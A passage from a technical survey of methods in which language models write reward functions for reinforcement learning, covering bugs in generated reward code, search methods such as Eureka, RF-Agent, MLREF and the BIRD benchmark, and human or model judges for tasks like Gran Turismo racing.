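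Simply adding two sound rewards cannot make a bad policy optimal if both rank the same intended policy highest. Returns add up:

$$J(\pi; R_1 + R_2) = J(\pi; R_1) + J(\pi; R_2),$$

so a policy that maximises both terms also maximises their sum. The result can be worse when the rewards favour different policies. Suppose three policies earn 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 6 and 6 from the two rewards. The sum favours the third, which is mediocre by either standard. Training can also stop at a bad policy before it reaches the best one. In the Oracle task, though, the faulty success check is enough to explain the problem, and testing each reward separately had not exposed it.

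### What the model reads

Source code shows how the simulator calculates each variable, but developers of commercial games and simulators often keep it private. A physical robot has control software, but no code defines the objects around it. When Xie and colleagues moved their policies to a real robot arm, they had to estimate the positions of cubes from camera images and depth measurements.

The usual alternative is a hand-written summary. Text2Reward uses a list of Python classes with short comments. The list gives half the width of a cube as 0.02 metres, for example, and describes a function that checks whether the gripper is holding an object. An expert writes the summary once per environment, and users then need only describe their task in a sentence or two. PRM4RL uses the same format. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also mentions work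 that generates rewards from video demonstrations.

The shortest description the model can be given is a list of variable names and types. An entry such as "cube position, three numbers" identifies a variable the model can use, but doesn't specify whether the numbers are in metres or centimetres, or whether they refer to the cube's centre or its base. The model has to guess, and a wrong guess can produce code that runs without errors but computes the wrong reward.

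### Mistakes in generated code

Text2Reward runs each new program and returns any error message to GPT-4. This step cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. It catches crashes, but as Tayal and colleagues note, the code must also match what the user meant.

A program that uses a nonexistent variable usually, but not always, crashes immediately. PRM4RL's example program looks for the object's starting position under the environment, while the summary lists it under the object. If the environment has no variable of that name, the program will crash only when the robot first lifts the object, perhaps hours into training. A short test with random actions would probably miss the mistake.

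Wrong units or reference points are harder to notice. One Text2Reward program was supposed to reward lifting a cube by 20 centimetres. The simulator measures height at the cube's centre, which starts at 2 centimetres, so success requires 22. With $z$ as the height in metres, GPT-4's reward for lifting was

$$-0.4\,|z - 0.2| + 0.1\max(z - 0.2,\ 0),$$

which is highest at 20 centimetres, just short of success. During training, this component could climb almost to its maximum while the success rate stayed near zero. Xie and colleagues found that rewards written with an expert example generally worked better, and they credit the clearer stages in the code. For this task, the version written with an example also includes the missing 2 centimetres.

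In the same program, units affect the balance between reward components. Heights are in metres, so raising the cube from the table to 20 centimetres adds 0.072 to the reward per step, less than the 0.2 added for gripping it.

A component can also be so large that it outweighs the rest. In Text2Reward's program for opening a cabinet door, the agent gets 1 point for every step on which the door is still, whether open or closed, plus 0.4 times the door's angle minus the target angle. Suppose the target is 1.5 radians, the discount factor is 0.95 and the other terms stay the same. Opening the door in 5 steps and leaving it open then earns about 6.3 more than never touching it, but taking 20 steps earns about 5.1 less. An agent that moves slowly early in training would therefore learn to leave the door alone. In the training record, the bonus for stillness would be near its maximum from the start,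 and the door's angle would hardly change. The mistake does not seem to have ruined training, since Xie and colleagues name door opening as a task where code written without an example sometimes did better.

### When the reward is not the problem

A reward function can use the simulator's full state, but the agent acts only on its observations. If those observations omit something important, a better reward may not help. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both the reward and the code that produces the observations. Their system, LIMEN, trains agents on each pair and prompts the model to improve on earlier pairs, using success rates and other feedback. It tries 30 pairs per task and keeps an archive of different designs, sorted by number of observations and complexity of the reward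 code. A search costs $3 to $11 in model fees and takes up to seven hours of computing on GPUs.

They tested it on three grid-world tasks and two robot tasks. In the second grid task, the agent has to put one object next to another. Searching over both programs led to a success rate of 99%, but searching over rewards alone reached only 19%. In a harder version with four rooms, the figures were 85% and 1%. (Elsewhere in the paper, the reward-only results are 2% and 4%, which leads to the same conclusion.)

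The default observation in these tasks is a 7-by-7 view of the squares around the agent. For the second task, Claude replaced it with 102 numbers, including the positions of both objects, the distance between them and the nearest free square beside the target. With these observations and the original sparse reward, agents succeeded 99% of the time, so they didn't need a better reward. But the observations come from the simulator's full state and include information that a real robot might not have.

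On one of the robot tasks, in which an arm had to follow a moving target to within 2 centimetres, the reward mattered more than the observations. Changing only the observations led to 0% success, changing only the reward to 70%, and changing both to 45%. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the model added too many observations. The combination of observations and reward that reached 45% had scored 67% during the search, which suggests that it was selected partly by luck.

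The second grid task provides the strongest evidence that reward alone is insufficient, since all five separate searches over both programs reached at least 87%. On the four-room task, two of five searches reached 76% and 69%, and the other three stayed below 10%. The 85% figure comes from retraining the best result for longer.

Even when LIMEN finds a successful pair, the reward can be badly written. In the easiest grid task, the agent has 80 steps to pick up an object. The reward gives 10 for picking it up and 1 for every step spent facing it. If picking up the object ends the run, the best policy is to stand facing it until the last step and only then pick it up, although Jaswal and colleagues describe this reward as preserving the correct optimal policy. A late pickup still counts as a success, so the reported 99% success rate would not reveal the delay.

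## Searching for a better reward on a fixed training budget

Testing each candidate reward takes at least part of a training run. BIRD, the benchmark in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, gives most methods eight candidates in each of five rounds and trains one policy per candidate, usually for a million steps. A single search therefore trains 40 policies, usually for a total of 40 million steps. On BIRD's two humanoid tasks, a search took an average of about 24 hours on an H200 graphics processor.

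A greedy method like Eureka uses little of the information from these trainings. In one of BIRD's runs, where a robot arm had to press a button, the best of eight first-round rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. Eureka revised the best one and dropped the other seven, along with any useful components. Later methods try to learn more from each training, or to use fewer or shorter ones.

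### Keeping more than one candidate

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2025) keeps a population of reward functions, divided into groups called islands. The language model writes a new reward by changing one from an island or combining several, and fitter rewards are more likely to be chosen for this. The new reward joins the island if its fitness is at least the island's average. In the original method, fitness comes from people comparing videos, but the search can also use an automatic score.

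*RF-Agent* uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a reward with its training results, and its children are revisions of it. To choose which reward to revise next, the program starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N}}+v\right).$$

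$Q$ reflects the fitness scores of the reward and its descendants, and $N$ counts visits to the node. The square-root term adds a bonus for rewards the search has rarely visited. The last term, $v$, comes from the language model's estimate of whether the reward can train an expert-level policy. It helps early on, when every policy may score near zero and $Q$ can't separate good rewards from bad ones.

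Suppose one reward has the top normalised value of 1 after eight visits, and its only sibling has 0.6 after one visit. Ignoring $v$, with $\lambda = 0.5$ the first scores 1.38 and the second 1.67, so the search explores the weaker reward. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the scores are 1.08 and 0.81, so the search returns to the stronger one. RF-Agent lowers $\lambda$ during the search to shift from exploring to refining. After each training run, it also moves the value of each of the trained reward's ancestors towards that of the ancestor's best child, so a mediocre reward can gain value from a good revision.

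The model revises the chosen reward in one of five ways: changing its structure, changing its weights, borrowing components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree, reasoning about the sequence of revisions so far, or writing a deliberately different reward. On a task where two hands turn a cup, one revision added a term for the distance to the handle. The next borrowed from other rewards and added a term for steady rotation, and a third added a term for steady movement.

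With GPT-4o and 80 candidates per method, RF-Agent averaged a human-normalised score of 2.68 on seven Isaac Gym tasks, against 2.00 for Eureka and 2.03 for REvolve. Most of this lead comes from the drawer task, which inflates normalised scores. Without that task, RF-Agent averages about 1.3 and Eureka 1.2 with GPT-4o, compared with about 1.2 and 0.8 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. A more elaborate search may therefore help most when the model's individual suggestions are poor. Such a search doesn't reduce the number of training runs, a limitation that *RF-Agent* acknowledges.

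### Fitting the numbers separately

A reward can have the right components but the wrong constants. Eureka's throwing reward, for instance, nearly doubled the human reward's success rate with two changed numbers. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches for structure and constants separately.

R\* searches for the reward's structure by keeping a population of rewards, having the language model revise them, and moving components from one reward to another. In BIRD's version, a quarter of each batch comes from these swaps, which don't require a call to the model. The language model also writes five small programs, called critics, that compare short segments of recorded rollouts, and R\* adjusts the reward's constants so that the reward agrees with the critics' comparisons.

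If one recorded attempt at lifting a cube scores 5 points for reaching and 1 for lifting, and a second scores 3 and 2, their totals are 6 and 5 when both components have a weight of 1. The preference formula from Motif then gives the second attempt a 27% chance of being better. If the critics prefer the second attempt, the lifting weight can be raised to 3, which changes the totals to 8 and 9 and the probability to 73%.

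According to a summary of *R\**, the method uses a comparison only if at least three of the five critics agree. If each critic must pick one of the two segments, at least three will always agree, so the rule excludes comparisons only if critics can also declare a tie. The critics, like the reward they correct, come from a language model, so both may reflect the same misunderstanding. Li and colleagues report that *R\** led to faster learning and higher final success than Eureka on eight manipulation tasks.

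Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, reuses similar components and tunes each component's constants separately using Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search method. The method treats a component as uncertain if it doesn't resemble other components in wording or meaning. Because this measures familiarity, a common mistake would look certain. Tuning components one at a time can also miss interactions. In the cube task, for example, the right reward for reaching depends on the size of the reward for lifting.

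### Fewer or shorter trainings

CARD, the method by Sun and colleagues, writes one reward per round and tests it before training by using it to score stored rollouts. If successful rollouts don't score higher than failed ones, CARD skips the training. When the rollouts are equally long, this test should catch a reward like the cube-lifting one described earlier, which gave a successful rollout less per step than a failed one.

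The test needs at least one stored success, and it covers only behaviour that some earlier policy has shown. A reward that favours hovering just below the target would pass if no stored rollout hovered. Strong language models may also write few rewards that such tests would reject. BIRD tried a simpler test, which checked that each reward scored an expert demonstration higher than random movement. BIRD removed the test after it rejected none of about 600 candidates.

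ROSKA, from *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024), saves training by not starting each policy from nothing. If $\theta_{\text{best}}$ stands for the numbers in the best earlier policy's neural network and $\theta_0$ for random ones, the new policy starts from

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the new policy is a copy of the old one, which already has basic skills but may adapt badly to a different reward, while with $\alpha = 0$ it starts from scratch. ROSKA searches for a good $\alpha$ for each reward, using Bayesian optimisation and short trial training runs. It also repeatedly prompts the language model for more candidate rewards until one beats the current best.

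ROSKA did better than Eureka on all six tasks while using 89% as many training steps. With the Shadow Hand, it averaged 24.3 successes in a row, against Eureka's 9.6. Always copying the whole policy gave 21.6 on this task, so searching for $\alpha$ adds less than reusing the policy does. On the humanoid task, however, copying the whole policy averaged 6.2, below the 7.2 from starting fresh, and its results varied widely.

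These scores don't show that ROSKA writes better rewards. A policy from the fifth round has learned from a sequence of rewards, and its skill may come from the earlier ones or from more training. A new policy trained on the last reward alone might do worse.

### A pool of reusable components

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced MLREF, which stores components instead of whole rewards. They argue that a model rewriting a complete program can easily lose a part that worked. A search goes as follows:

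1. The language model analyses the task and lists the variables it can use. It then writes three versions of a pool, each with four to six components. Every component has a name, a list of inputs and a stated purpose.
2. MLREF picks up to five components from each pool, combines them in a weighted sum and trains a policy on it.
3. MLREF discards any pool that scored too far below the best result so far and merges the rest. If two pools have different versions of the same component, it keeps the one from the better pool. If every pool did badly, it rolls back to the previous merged pool.
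4. The model reviews the results, including failures, and adds, deletes, modifies or rewrites components. MLREF then returns to step 2.

MLREF sets each reward component's weight by averaging two kinds of credit. The first is the weight that the language model proposes. The second measures how closely the component's reward tracked the policy's fitness score during training, allowing for a delay between the two. Before averaging, MLREF smooths both credits over rounds and converts each to shares that add up to 1.

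| Component | Model's share | Correlation with fitness | Share from correlation | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Lift | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Smoothness | 0.20 | −0.2 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

This invented example converts correlations to shares using MLREF's own settings, which strongly favour the highest correlation. When choosing components for the next reward, MLREF also gives a bonus to those it has seldom used.

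A component's correlation with success is weak evidence that it contributes. A robot may need the reaching reward to find the cube, but once it reaches reliably, that reward stops changing while success continues to rise. A useless component can also rise alongside success. Correlation doesn't depend on scale either, so it can't help correct a component whose values are a hundred times larger than the others'. The prompts include an instruction for the model to keep component values in a similar range.

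Merging has a similar problem, because two components may each have worked in their own pools, but nobody has trained a policy on both together. Rollback prevents a bad round from replacing the stored pool, but the next reward may still perform worse than the last.

### MLREF against Eureka and RF-Agent

Liu and colleagues reran Eureka and RF-Agent on 17 tasks to compare them with MLREF, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash for all three methods. Eureka and RF-Agent each got 80 training runs per task. MLREF got 81, split into three separate searches of 27 runs, and returned the best result of the three. They then trained five new policies on each final reward, for longer than during the search.

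These are the success rates on the ten two-handed manipulation tasks, with standard deviations.

| Task | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Stack | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.14 ± 0.10 | 0.31 ± 0.24 | MLREF |
| Bottle Cap | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | Eureka |
| Catch Abreast | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.66 ± 0.05 | 0.64 ± 0.06 | Eureka |
| Catch Underarm | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | Eureka |
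| Door Close Outward | 0.27 ± 0.13 | 0.42 ± 0.27 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | RF-Agent |
| Grasp and Place | 0.71 ± 0.35 | 0.18 ± 0.13 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | Eureka |
| Kettle | 0.44 ± 0.38 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | RF-Agent |
| Lift Underarm | 0.57 ± 0.47 | 0.51 ± 0.39 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | MLREF |
| Over | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | RF-Agent |
| Swing Cup | 0.95 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.36 | 0.74 ± 0.29 | Eureka |
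| Average | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 | MLREF |

MLREF had the best average but led on only two of the ten tasks, while Eureka led on five. Most of MLREF's advantage comes from Lift Underarm. Without that task, MLREF averages 0.68 and Eureka 0.67.

Many of the spreads are wide. Eureka's 0.57 ± 0.47 on Lift Underarm suggests that some policies trained with the same reward learned the task and others failed almost completely. The spreads also cover only repeated training runs on one final reward. A second search would produce a different reward, and the table doesn't show how much the result would change.

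Liu and colleagues group the other seven tasks as locomotion, although three involve robot hands or an arm. MLREF led on four of them, and its average normalised score across all seven was 3.29, against 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. The drawer task again has an outsized effect on the average. MLREF opened the drawer almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 against RF-Agent's 0.701, but its normalised score on this task is nearly 14. Without the drawer task, the averages are about 1.64 for Eureka, 1.56 for MLREF and 1.49 for RF-Agent, using the human and sparse scores from *RF-Agent*.

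Liu and colleagues also removed parts of MLREF on three tasks. It kept an average of 73% of its performance without the pool, 64% without the adjusted weights, and 53% without the model's written reviews. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o reduced performance the most, to 41% of the original, and success on the bottle task fell from 0.99 to 0.04. The pool is MLREF's main new idea, yet removing it reduced performance the least, and nearly all of that loss was on Block Stack, where results vary greatly. The choice of language model seems to matter at least as much as the search method, and published comparisons often change both.

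### Comparing methods on equal terms

BIRD, from October 2026, addresses this problem by putting 14 published methods in one framework. Each method is a short file of settings that specify how to write rewards, check them, train policies, evaluate the results and select rewards for the next round. Methods that share a setting run the same code for it. For example, RDA, a method by Lee and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to judge rollouts. Like Eureka, it keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so the two share ranking code in BIRD even though their scores come from different sources. Researchers can also use a setting from one method in another.

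The researchers compared six methods (Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and RDA) on up to 21 tasks:

- ten from Meta-World, in which a robot arm handles objects such as drawers and windows
- five from MuJoCo, mostly simple walking, hopping or swimming bodies
- four from Assistax, in which a robot helps a person with activities such as eating
- two from HumanoidBench, walking and crawling

They ran each search ten times per task on the first two benchmarks and five times on the others. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards and never saw the reference reward. Within each benchmark, every method used the same learning algorithm and settings. Each method got 40 training runs, except CARD, which trained four policies and ran only on Meta-World and MuJoCo. Training runs on Assistax lasted 20 million steps because it simulates quickly.

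On Meta-World and MuJoCo, the researchers chose a weaker learning algorithm because a stronger one solves several of the Meta-World tasks with almost any reasonable reward, which would hide differences between methods.

The methods performed surprisingly similarly. REvolve was the strongest overall and second to RDA on HumanoidBench. None of the others consistently outperformed another by more than the uncertainty in the results. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than expected given that it had a tenth of the budget.

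These results differ from those in *RF-Agent*, where RF-Agent clearly beat REvolve. The studies used different tasks and models. BIRD also ran reduced versions of several methods, cutting Eureka's 16 candidates per round to eight, REvolve's 13 islands to three and RF-Agent's 11 rounds to five. A tree search can build only a small tree in five rounds, so RF-Agent might do better with a larger budget.

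### Which design choices helped

To find out what makes a method work, the researchers tested 30 design choices one at a time. They added each to whichever of Eureka, RDA and CARD it could apply to, and ran nine tasks with five searches each. They measured the effect as

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{score with the choice} - \text{score without it}}{\text{standard deviation of scores without it}}.$$

For example, a rise in average success from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as 0.5 if the original scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Only four choices clearly helped:

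- **Best checkpoint.** Training pauses at up to 20 points to test the policy. Instead of the final version, the method evaluates the one that earned the most under its own reward.
- **Summarised feedback.** The model gets a summary of the results.
- **Task success as fitness.** The method ranks rewards by how often their policies complete the task.
- **A short history.** The prompt includes the last four turns of the search.

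The best-checkpoint rule needs no extra training and protects against a policy that gets worse late in a run. But it uses the candidate reward to choose a checkpoint, so if that reward is faulty, it could select the checkpoint that exploits the fault most. Ranking by task success helps, as expected, because the benchmark often measures task success.

Several prominent ideas showed no clear benefit, including islands, a larger population, starting from the best earlier policy and supplying the simulator's source code. Feedback on individual reward components showed no clear benefit either, although Ma and colleagues had found that Eureka did worse without it. These ideas may still be useful, because effects differed greatly between tasks and an average can hide a benefit to one method on hard tasks. Conversely, if 30 useless choices were tested with 95% intervals, about one would look helpful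 by chance.

### Many first drafts or many revisions

With a fixed budget, a search can try many candidates per round for a few rounds, or a few per round for many rounds. BIRD tested this by running Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks with 80 candidates. The settings ranged from writing all 80 in a single round, without feedback, to revising one reward 80 times.

They first compared results after 16 candidates. On seven tasks, how the candidates were divided into rounds made little difference. On three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object to a goal), a single round of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. On pushing an object, more rounds did worse, but the difference was within the range of chance.

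When all 80 candidates were used, dividing them into rounds differently had little effect on success rate. Ten rounds of eight and a single round of 80 each averaged 0.01 higher than five rounds of 16. On the three tasks with the most room for improvement, their leads were 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, with wide uncertainty. Shrinking the rounds from 40 candidates to five, or growing them from five to 40, also made little difference.

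BIRD's results suggest that feedback matters when a search can try only a few candidates, but that a strong model can often make up for missing feedback with more attempts. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that revision was indispensable. BIRD's finding may not hold for weaker models or harder tasks. The scores also come from the best single training run in each search, so luck contributes to all of them. A wide search can be faster, since someone with enough machines can train all 80 policies at once instead of waiting for each round.

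BIRD also found diminishing returns from extra rounds, and suggests this is because most rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. Choosing when to stop is still an open problem. *R²E* (2026), which gives the language model separate roles for exploring new rewards and cautiously refining good ones, leaves this problem to future work, along with how to learn from failed rewards.

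### Two simple recipes

The researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started with RDA and tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that existing methods had not mastered. They stopped when one configuration beat RDA's success rate by 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32.

The result, ERA-U, makes five additions to RDA. The language model describes its design before writing the code, and training uses the best-checkpoint rule. The judge receives numerical information about the robot's state as well as images, and it gives two ratings on a continuous scale. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher. ERA-U is unsupervised: it has no access to the benchmark score or the reference reward. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward, or by task success on Meta-World.

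To rank all eight methods, the researchers compared every pair of searches by different methods on the same task and converted the wins into chess-style ratings. ERA-S came first, clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U came second, clearly ahead of RDA. ERA-U's position relative to REvolve is less certain, because the study elsewhere reports that REvolve was the only supervised method ERA-U did not outrank. The top two places stayed the same when the researchers excluded every task they had used during development.

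The recipes had the highest average on 13 of 20 tasks (ERA-S on nine, ERA-U on three, and a tie between them on one), and an older method had the highest on the other seven. These counts exclude a pole-balancing task on which every method got the maximum.

It is hard to tell which additions mattered. The configuration just before ERA-U was only 0.01 ahead of RDA. The final change added the best-checkpoint rule but also turned off early stopping and raised average training from 13.5 to 40 million steps per search. RDA had the same full budget, so the comparison is still fair.

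Both recipes also start each policy from the best earlier one, as RDA does. A policy in the fifth round can therefore have trained for five million steps, compared with one million for a policy from Eureka or REvolve. This may explain some of the recipes' lead over those methods, but not ERA-U's lead over RDA.

### Spending the budget in practice

For a similar robot task, these results favour starting with a strong language model and a simple loop. Saving the best checkpoint and keeping a short history add almost no overhead. If the first round produces a good policy, more rounds may add little. If it doesn't, revising the best reward functions is probably a better use of a small budget than writing new ones from scratch. Tree search and larger populations are worth trying when the simple loop stalls or the model is weak, but adopting them makes sense only if they outperform it with the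 same number of training runs.

It also makes sense to reserve part of the budget for repeated runs. Training several policies on the final reward tests whether that reward works reliably. For anyone choosing between search methods, it is more important to repeat the whole search, which tests whether the method itself works reliably.

BIRD supports this advice only within limits. It covers only robot control, and one main model wrote every reward, so the ranking might change with another model. The benchmarks are public, and the model may have learned about some tasks in training. High scores did not always mean natural or safe movement. BIRD also didn't study how much computation each method used, so it doesn't identify which one reaches a given score with the least. CARD's results with four training runs suggest that many users may need far fewer than 40.

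## Choosing between rewards without a success score

Most of the search methods described so far keep whichever reward does best on a fitness function, but nobody has written a fitness function for tasks like scrambling an egg or racing fairly. Hazra and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because anyone who could design a good fitness function could arguably have designed a good reward just as easily.

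That claim is too strong for some tasks. A fitness function doesn't have to guide early learning, and it can score a whole run instead of a single step. The cube's fitness function is a one-line check, while its dense reward needs three weighted terms. Hazra and colleagues themselves wrote fitness functions for all three of their test tasks to compare methods.

A success score doesn't solve the problem when the hard part is defining success. If nobody can say how much contact between racing cars is fair, the score is as hard to specify as the reward. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* points out that a good measure may also exist but be too expensive to use during a search, for example because it requires a panel of expert judges.

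Whatever replaces the fitness function can be slow, though. Training on one candidate reward may take millions of reward calculations, but a search over 80 candidates needs only 80 judgments. People can make that many, and so can a large model that would be far too slow to compute the reward during training. A language model can also write its own metrics and apply them to the recorded runs.

### Human comments and human choices

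The simplest approach is to have a person watch the trained agent and describe what is wrong. In the interactive version of Text2Reward, the model writes one reward function, a person comments on the resulting behaviour, and the model revises the code. Each round produces only one candidate, so there is no need to rank them.

Ma and colleagues used such comments in Eureka's humanoid running task, where the fitness score is the robot's speed. The resulting robot scored 5.58, compared with 7.53 for the one trained with Eureka's best ordinary reward. When 20 people compared videos of the two robots, 15 preferred the slower one, which had a more stable gait. If viewers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. Choosing by fitness score would therefore have selected the reward whose robot most viewers liked less, even on a task where success looks easy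 to measure.

Comments can guide changes to a reward function, but a search with many candidates also needs a way to choose between them. REvolve, the population search by Hazra and colleagues, gets its fitness scores from people. Evaluators watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and choose the better clip in each pair or declare a tie. They also tick boxes to mark which aspects of the behaviour were satisfactory and which need work, and a template turns their answers into text for GPT-4.

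Evaluators find it easier to choose between two clips than to give each a mark out of ten. Almost every policy is bad early in a search and most are decent later, so evaluators who gave marks would have to keep adjusting their scale. A choice between two clips stays valid as policies improve, so REvolve can reuse old choices when it rates new rewards.

Ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation, for a total of 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. Watching the clips one after another would take about 27 hours.

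*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated cars to provoke accidents for which a self-driving car is to blame. Blame is hard to put into a formula, so a person looks at metrics and videos for a batch of rewards and picks only the best and the worst. This is less work than comparing every pair. With six rewards, it settles nine of the 15 possible pairs, and the search mainly needs the best reward.

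### How pairwise choices become a ranking

REvolve converts choices into scores with the Elo system from chess. Every reward starts with a rating $\sigma$ of 1500. When the policies from rewards A and B meet, A's expected result and new rating are

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}, \qquad \sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A),$$

where $f$ is 1 if the evaluator prefers A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the evaluator prefers B. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction.

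If A wins the first comparison, A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484, because the expected result was 0.5. If B wins the second, 17.5 points move from A to B because B had the lower rating, which leaves B at 1501.5 and A at 1498.5. Each has won once, but the later winner is 3 points ahead. Elo ratings therefore depend slightly on the order of the comparisons, which makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline, but not for recordings of a fixed policy.

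The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the comparisons at once. It uses the preference formula from Motif, with policies in place of messages. If $e^{r}$ is a policy's strength, its chance of beating another policy is its strength divided by the sum of their strengths.

Suppose A beats B in three out of four comparisons, and B beats C in three out of four. The best-fitting strengths are in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If a judge compares every pair once, the ranking is by number of wins. Neither fitted strengths nor win counts can represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

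For the final comparison, Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators to rate the best policy from each method. The "automatic" versions used a handwritten fitness function instead of human judgments.

| Task | REvolve, human | REvolve, automatic | Eureka, human | Eureka, automatic | Expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1529 | 1499 | 1411 | 1397 |
| Humanoid running | 1586 | 1514 | 1557 | 1434 | 1407 |
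| Opening a door by hand | 1594 | 1524 | 1522 | 1443 | 1415 |

A human driver using the same simulator got an Elo rating of 1586, just ahead of REvolve. Human feedback raised the ratings of both methods on every task, by 46 to 123 points. Under the Elo formula, these gains mean that people should prefer the policy from the human-guided search 57% to 67% of the time.

More surprisingly, the human-guided searches also did better on the handwritten fitness functions, even though the automatic versions had used those functions to choose their winners. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback contained too little detail on some tasks. But the evaluators supplied both the choices and the ticked boxes, so it isn't clear which helped. Each result also comes from only two random seeds.

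### A model as judge in Gran Turismo

The system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, from November 2025, uses a vision-language model for most of the watching. Its task was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship" in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers kept the wording vague on purpose, so as not to hint at a good reward. Each of the four rounds goes as follows:

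1. GPT-4o reads the goal and a commented list of the game's variables. It describes the reward components in words, then writes the code and the weights. It does this ten times.
2. The system runs each program on random states and actions, and returns any errors to the model.
3. A filter keeps five of the ten rewards, based on how well they fit the judge's earlier choices, though it had too little data to help much.
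4. The system trains an agent on each of the five, for a fifth of the usual training time. From the second round on, the agents also learn from the previous winner's recorded experience.
5. GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs of agents, and a Bradley–Terry model picks the winner.
6. A person watches the winner and writes comments. These go back to GPT-4o with the winning code and its training record.

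Step 5 is complicated because a race is long. The judge gets the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner, cut into 15-second clips at ten frames per second. For each clip, it sees both agents' frames and numerical data from the game, then describes and compares what the agents do. A language model then reads all the descriptions and names the better agent; it can't declare a tie. The researchers always showed the two agents together because the judge only has to get the difference between them right, so an error that affects both descriptions equally does no harm.

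The system trains 20 agents per search, but the person comments on only four. Training still takes a lot of computing time. The benchmark was GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward that experts had refined over time. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate, the 20 short trainings in a search would take about 40 days on the same equipment, or eight days on five sets of that equipment.

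The researchers ran each of three versions of the search ten times, then ran full-length training with the final rewards. In one version, the language model wrote a single reward per round and a person commented on it, as in Text2Reward. Another version kept the full search, but a language model gave the comments instead of a person.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
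| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best agent's average distance from the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

An agent is valid if it stays within limits on collisions and leaving the track. GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from the leader, and an expert human player averaged 549 metres.

The full system and the version without human comments used the same judge to pick winners and differed only in who wrote the comments. Without the person, the number of valid agents fell from ten to three, which is very unlikely to be chance. It fell only to eight when the person stayed but the search and the judge were removed. The judge may still have helped to find the fastest agents, but the difference between three out of ten and one out of ten could easily be luck. All the human comments came from one of the researchers, who knew the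 game and reinforcement learning, so another person's comments might help less.

For goals without a benchmark, the researchers relied on people's impressions. They asked the system for an agent that races in reverse and one that drifts as much as possible, and a single search was enough for each. They could not tell how close to optimal these agents were.

### Proxies for sportsmanship

The search didn't use a score, but the researchers needed one to evaluate the finished agents. Each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 cars controlled by the game. The researchers measured its finishing place, time in contact with other cars and time off the track. They set limits on the last two at the highest values among five GT Sophy agents, and counted any agent that exceeded them as finishing last.

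Contact time and time off the track are proxies for sportsmanship. A car hit from behind gets the same contact time as one that causes the crash, and a car that forces a rival off the road without touching it gets none. GT Sophy's own reward is more precise here, because one of its eight terms is meant to identify which car was at fault. The researchers ran 100 races per agent but kept only the middle half by performance, so the results might not reflect an occasional disastrous race.

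All 200 of the generated rewards that the researchers examined contained some term for avoiding collisions and some penalty for leaving the track, so "valid" means that an agent did well on two things its reward already encouraged. Expert human judges evaluate production versions of GT Sophy, but they did not evaluate the agents trained on the generated rewards.

### How often the judge agrees with people

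As a direct test of the judge, ten people who knew the game watched pairs of agents from ten randomly chosen rounds and picked the better driver. At least two people evaluated each pair.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 79% |
| Judge with people, using video and game data | 74% |
| Judge with people, using game data only | 71% |
| Judge with people, using video only | 63% |

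Guessing would give 50%. The judge got most of its accuracy from numbers such as speed and position. Adding video, which was all that people had, raised agreement by only about 3 percentage points. A vision-language model may therefore do much worse on a task where no simulator supplies the numbers.

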